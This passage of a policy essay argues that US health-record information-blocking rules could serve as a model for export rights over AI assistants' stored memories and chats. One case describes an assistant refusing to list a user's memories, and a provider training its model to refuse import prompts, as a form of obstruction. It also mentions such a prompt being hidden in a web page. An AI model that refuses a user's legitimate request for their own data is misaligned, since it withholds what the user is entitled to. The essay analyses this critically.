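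A private lawsuit has had a clearer effect. Real Time Medical Systems, an analytics company, used automated software to read nursing-home records held by PointClickCare, which then put up visual puzzles that the software could not solve. Patients and companies can't sue under the Cures Act itself, so Real Time brought an unfair-competition claim under Maryland law and argued that the puzzles were information blocking. PointClickCare replied that the automated traffic slowed its system and created security risks. In 2024, a federal judge ordered PointClickCare to stop blocking access while the case continued, and an appeals court upheld the order in March 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird expects more suits of this kind.

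### What the complaints show

ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026), posted on March 31, counts 1,888 submissions since April 2021, of which 1,792 appeared to be claims of possible information blocking. Patients filed 1,096 of these claims. Of all the claims, 1,407 were against care providers and 293 against developers of certified software. The claims are allegations that may not have been investigated, and ONC's analysts inferred who was complaining about whom from the text of each claim.

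The count had reached 2,450 by October 12, according to Reynolds, and the rate of new claims is rising. ASTP/ONC (2025) had counted 1,336 by the end of August 2025, or about 25 a month. The rate rose to about 65 a month over the next seven months and has been about 100 since then. The first increase coincides with the publicity about enforcement, which may have made people more willing to complain.

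Complaints can therefore rise even if blocking has fallen, as the survey of health information exchanges that Olsen reported in July suggests. Exchanges see far more traffic than any patient does, yet exchanges and networks had filed only seven of the claims in ONC's March count. Patients mostly deal with a clinic, so they may also blame it for a fault in its software. A regulator that relied on complaints alone would learn much more about how clinic staff treat patients than about problems with software interfaces.

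The bias would be worse for assistants, because users notice when an archive never arrives, but they notice a missing memory summary only if they know what the assistant holds.

### The October 2026 rule

ONC had proposed narrowing the exceptions in December 2025. McDermott Will & Schulte's *ASTP relaxes certification criteria, tightens info blocking exceptions* explains that the changes, together with new guidance, would have left fewer grounds for denying a request. The proposal would have altered the manner exception and removed or limited one way to call a request infeasible after offering alternatives.

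The final HTI-5 rule left these changes out. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed the delay and said that ONC had taken its objections seriously. The existing exceptions therefore remain in force, and a company that wants to refuse a request can still use some arguments that ONC had planned to take away.

HTI-5 also reduced the certification requirements, though by much less than ONC first proposed. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule cuts 14 of the 60 criteria, rather than the proposed 34, and revises seven. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives the projected savings as $1.55 billion, the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever. ONC had projected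 about the same total for the much larger cut, so either the 14 cuts and seven revisions account for most of those savings or ONC changed how it estimated them.

A rule of January 2024 required certified software to show clinicians what data a predictive tool had learned from and how developers had tested it. HTI-5 removes that requirement less than three years later. A regulator can withdraw a transparency requirement more easily than a legislature can repeal one, so a law on assistants should itself require the most important labels showing where an assistant's conclusions come from.

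### A draft rule for assistants

The American ban does not reach ordinary consumer assistants, because their makers are not care providers, developers of certified record software or health networks. An equivalent rule would have to settle the following:

| Element | American health rules | Draft for assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Care providers, certified developers, and networks | Every company whose assistant keeps a user model between chats, with extra duties above one million monthly users |
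| Which data | Electronic information that providers use to make decisions about a patient | Everything stored about a user that the assistant can use when it answers, with origin, dates and corrections |
| How fast | No unnecessary delay; under HIPAA, 15 days from 2027 | Notes and summaries at once, chats within two days |
| What price | Free for patients' own electronic access | Free for the user and for the service the user chooses |
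| Exceptions | Ten | Security, other people's privacy, safety and infeasibility |
| Who tests | Independent laboratories and certification bodies | Independent laboratories using ordinary accounts |

Even small companies should have to offer a plain download and not obstruct users who leave, because some of the most intimate conversations take place in small companion apps. Only large companies should have to build direct transfers to other services. The one-million threshold is a judgement, and a legislature could reasonably set it elsewhere.

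The stricter knowledge standard, "knew or should have known", suits all makers of AI assistants. American law applies a less strict standard to doctors because they often don't control the software they use. An assistant's maker designs both the memory and the export button, so it should know if the export leaves out anything in the memory.

The health rules define the data they cover by how the data are used, and this works well for assistants too. The export should include any sentence about the user that the assistant can load into its context window, whether the user stated it or the system inferred it. This definition would cover inferences, which European portability law leaves out. For vectors and personal adapters, the provider would export the chats, ratings and choices they came from. The rule would not cover guesses that the model makes during a reply and never stores.

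*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes a November rule from health regulators that halves the time care providers have to give patients their records, from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension of 30 days. Care providers have until July 2027 to comply.

Assistant providers can respond much faster. Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT data from 65 people, who had about 32 notes each. At 100 characters a note, that is roughly three kilobytes, less than many emails, so a provider has no technical reason to make the user wait. Chat archives are larger, but two days is enough time to assemble them and confirm the requester's identity.

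The November rule also makes transfers to patients' own health apps free. Exports from an assistant should be free too, and a provider should not be able to demand a share of the new service's revenue. If a company requests a fresh copy every few minutes, the provider could charge it for the extra cost.

The privacy exception would let a provider help the user remove a friend's details, but not withhold the whole file because a friend appears in it. The safety exception would cover, for example, the rules behind a self-harm warning if disclosing them would help somebody evade it. A provider that relies on any exception would have to name it in writing within two days, release everything it does not cover and tell the user how to appeal. Trade secrecy would not be an exception because the export contains sentences and chats, not the method that produced them.

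Third parties certify health record software under a program that follows international standards for independent assessment (ONC, 2024). Certified products have still produced summaries that others could misread. A laboratory should therefore run the planted-facts test on accounts that the provider can't distinguish from real ones, and check that the export includes every fact that changes the assistant's answers.

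Suppose 200 planted facts all appear in the export. If the export omitted each fact independently with a probability of 1.5%, this would happen less than 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The provider could still leave out a kind of entry that nobody planted, so inspectors also need the power to compare an export with the stored data.

The American law is vague about what counts as one violation. Keane remarked that it "doesn't say exactly what an instance constitutes" and that penalties could therefore be large in theory. For an assistant with 100 million users, one omitted file could count as a single violation and cost $1 million, which a large company would hardly notice. If each user counted separately, the maximum would be $100 trillion, which no court would enforce. A daily fine for each obstructive practice, capped at a percentage of the company's revenue, would be easier to predict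 and large enough to matter.

OIG gives priority to complaints involving patient harm, long duration, financial loss or actual knowledge. Few complaints about a missing recipe preference would meet similar criteria. The draft should therefore add a small automatic payment to users whose exports arrive late, and let consumer groups complain on behalf of many users. ONC's *Information Blocking Bootcamp 201* (2025) confirms that patients can already have someone else file complaints for them.

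### Three cases

Suppose a user asks for everything an assistant has stored. The archive contains four years of chats but not the memory summary, which includes the line "Avoids gluten; the sponge cake was for a friend." The provider might defend the omission by saying that the user can copy the summary from the settings page, or that a new assistant can write its own from the chats.

Neither answer complies with the draft. The settings page may omit details that still affect replies, and the chats don't contain the correction the user made on that page, so the gluten error could return. The provider should have known that the summary was missing, so it has broken the rule. If the provider assembles a new summary for each reply, it must export the stored entries it uses.

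Another user requests an archive and receives it a week later. This complies with the GDPR's one-month limit and would comply with HIPAA's new 15-day limit if the archive were a medical record. Under the information-blocking rules, whether the delay was allowed would depend on the reason for it.

Under the draft, the notes are late after a few minutes, while the chats are five days late unless an exception applies. A request from an unfamiliar device might justify holding the archive for a day while the provider warns the account's owner. A long queue would not, at least if it happens every week. The provider would owe the automatic payment, but an isolated delay would not justify a large fine.

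Deliberate delay is more serious, and an auditor can look for it. The auditor could request archives from 40 similar accounts, half of which had just been used to ask the assistant how to move to a competitor. If the archives for those 20 accounts took much longer to arrive than the others, the provider would have to explain the difference.

Suppose a user pastes a competitor's import prompt into their old assistant, and it refuses to list its memories for security reasons. The concern is genuine, because a jealous partner could enter the same prompt, or it could be hidden in a web page the assistant reads.

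The conditions in the American security exception help distinguish protection from obstruction. The provider should be able to name the risk, show that its measure fits that risk and apply the measure equally to every destination. Asking for a password before listing memories would meet these conditions. Refusing an instruction hidden in a web page would also meet them, because the user never made the request. Blocking Anthropic's import prompt while answering the same request in different words would not, because a thief could reword the prompt.

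The provider may also refuse the prompt for everyone, provided the refusal directs users to a complete download that works immediately. This resembles the manner exception, and the download may well be more accurate than a list the model writes. If the user finds no such download, the refusal is obstruction, whatever reason the assistant gave.

### Mandates, voluntary tools and competition law

Companies have built some useful tools without being required to. Anthropic and Google, for example, offer import tools, which help them win other companies' users. That motive is much weaker for export tools. ChatGPT's export archive apparently no longer includes saved memories, and whatever the reason, no contract or specific rule clearly prevented the change.

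Import prompts also work only as long as the old assistant answers them, and any company could train its model to refuse. So even someone who prefers voluntary tools has reason to support a ban on obstruction, because the ban would protect existing tools and be easy to obey.

General competition law requires no new statute, imposes no file format and costs small companies almost nothing. However, it mainly restrains companies with market power, and a company can lock users in without having any. A person with three years of history in a small companion app is locked in even if the app has few other users. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the US Supreme Court accepted that a company might exploit locked-in customers despite competition for new ones, but plaintiffs have rarely won with that theory since. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the court held that even a monopolist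 usually has no duty to help its rivals.

European law is more favourable to people who want to switch, but a ruling can take more than six years, which is longer than most people have used an AI assistant. In 2018 the energy company Enel X asked Google to make its app for finding charging points work with Android Auto, the system that shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that such a refusal could be an abuse of a dominant position even if the app could survive without Android Auto.

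The information-blocking ban weakens the case for a mandate, because a detailed law with large fines has produced no public penalty in ten years. The ban may still have changed behaviour, as the exchanges' survey and the PointClickCare order suggest, but standard interfaces and the growth of national networks could also explain much of the improvement. A legislature that copied the ban's definition without paying for investigators and laboratories should expect a similar delay.

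Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. If complying costs $200,000 a year regardless of a company's size, a provider with 100 million users would pay a fifth of a cent per user, while one with 20,000 would pay $10. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. The GDPR covers far more than exports, so a narrow rule should do less damage, but the finding is a good reason to limit small companies' duties to providing a download and not obstructing users.

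A mandate could also lock in a format before anyone knows which one works. Federal rules required certified health record software to support an older document format, C-CDA, and HTI-5 still keeps it for several more years, although ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents FHIR interfaces as the future. The rule is also meant to leave room for newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol. If an assistant rule passed in 2024 had specified a list of saved memories, it might not have covered ChatGPT's later summaries.

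Phone chargers show what can happen without a mandate and the risk of imposing one too early. In 2009 manufacturers agreed with the European Commission to adopt micro-USB voluntarily. The number of connector types fell from about 30 to three, but Apple kept its own. A law requiring micro-USB would have made Apple switch, but it would also have hindered the move to the better USB-C, which appeared in 2014. The EU required USB-C for new phones from December 2024.

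An assistant rule can avoid most of this risk by specifying what an export must contain but not its layout, with the regulator reviewing the list of required fields every two years. Differing layouts would be a small inconvenience to users, who would lose much more if providers could leave out the summary while lawmakers waited for a perfect format.
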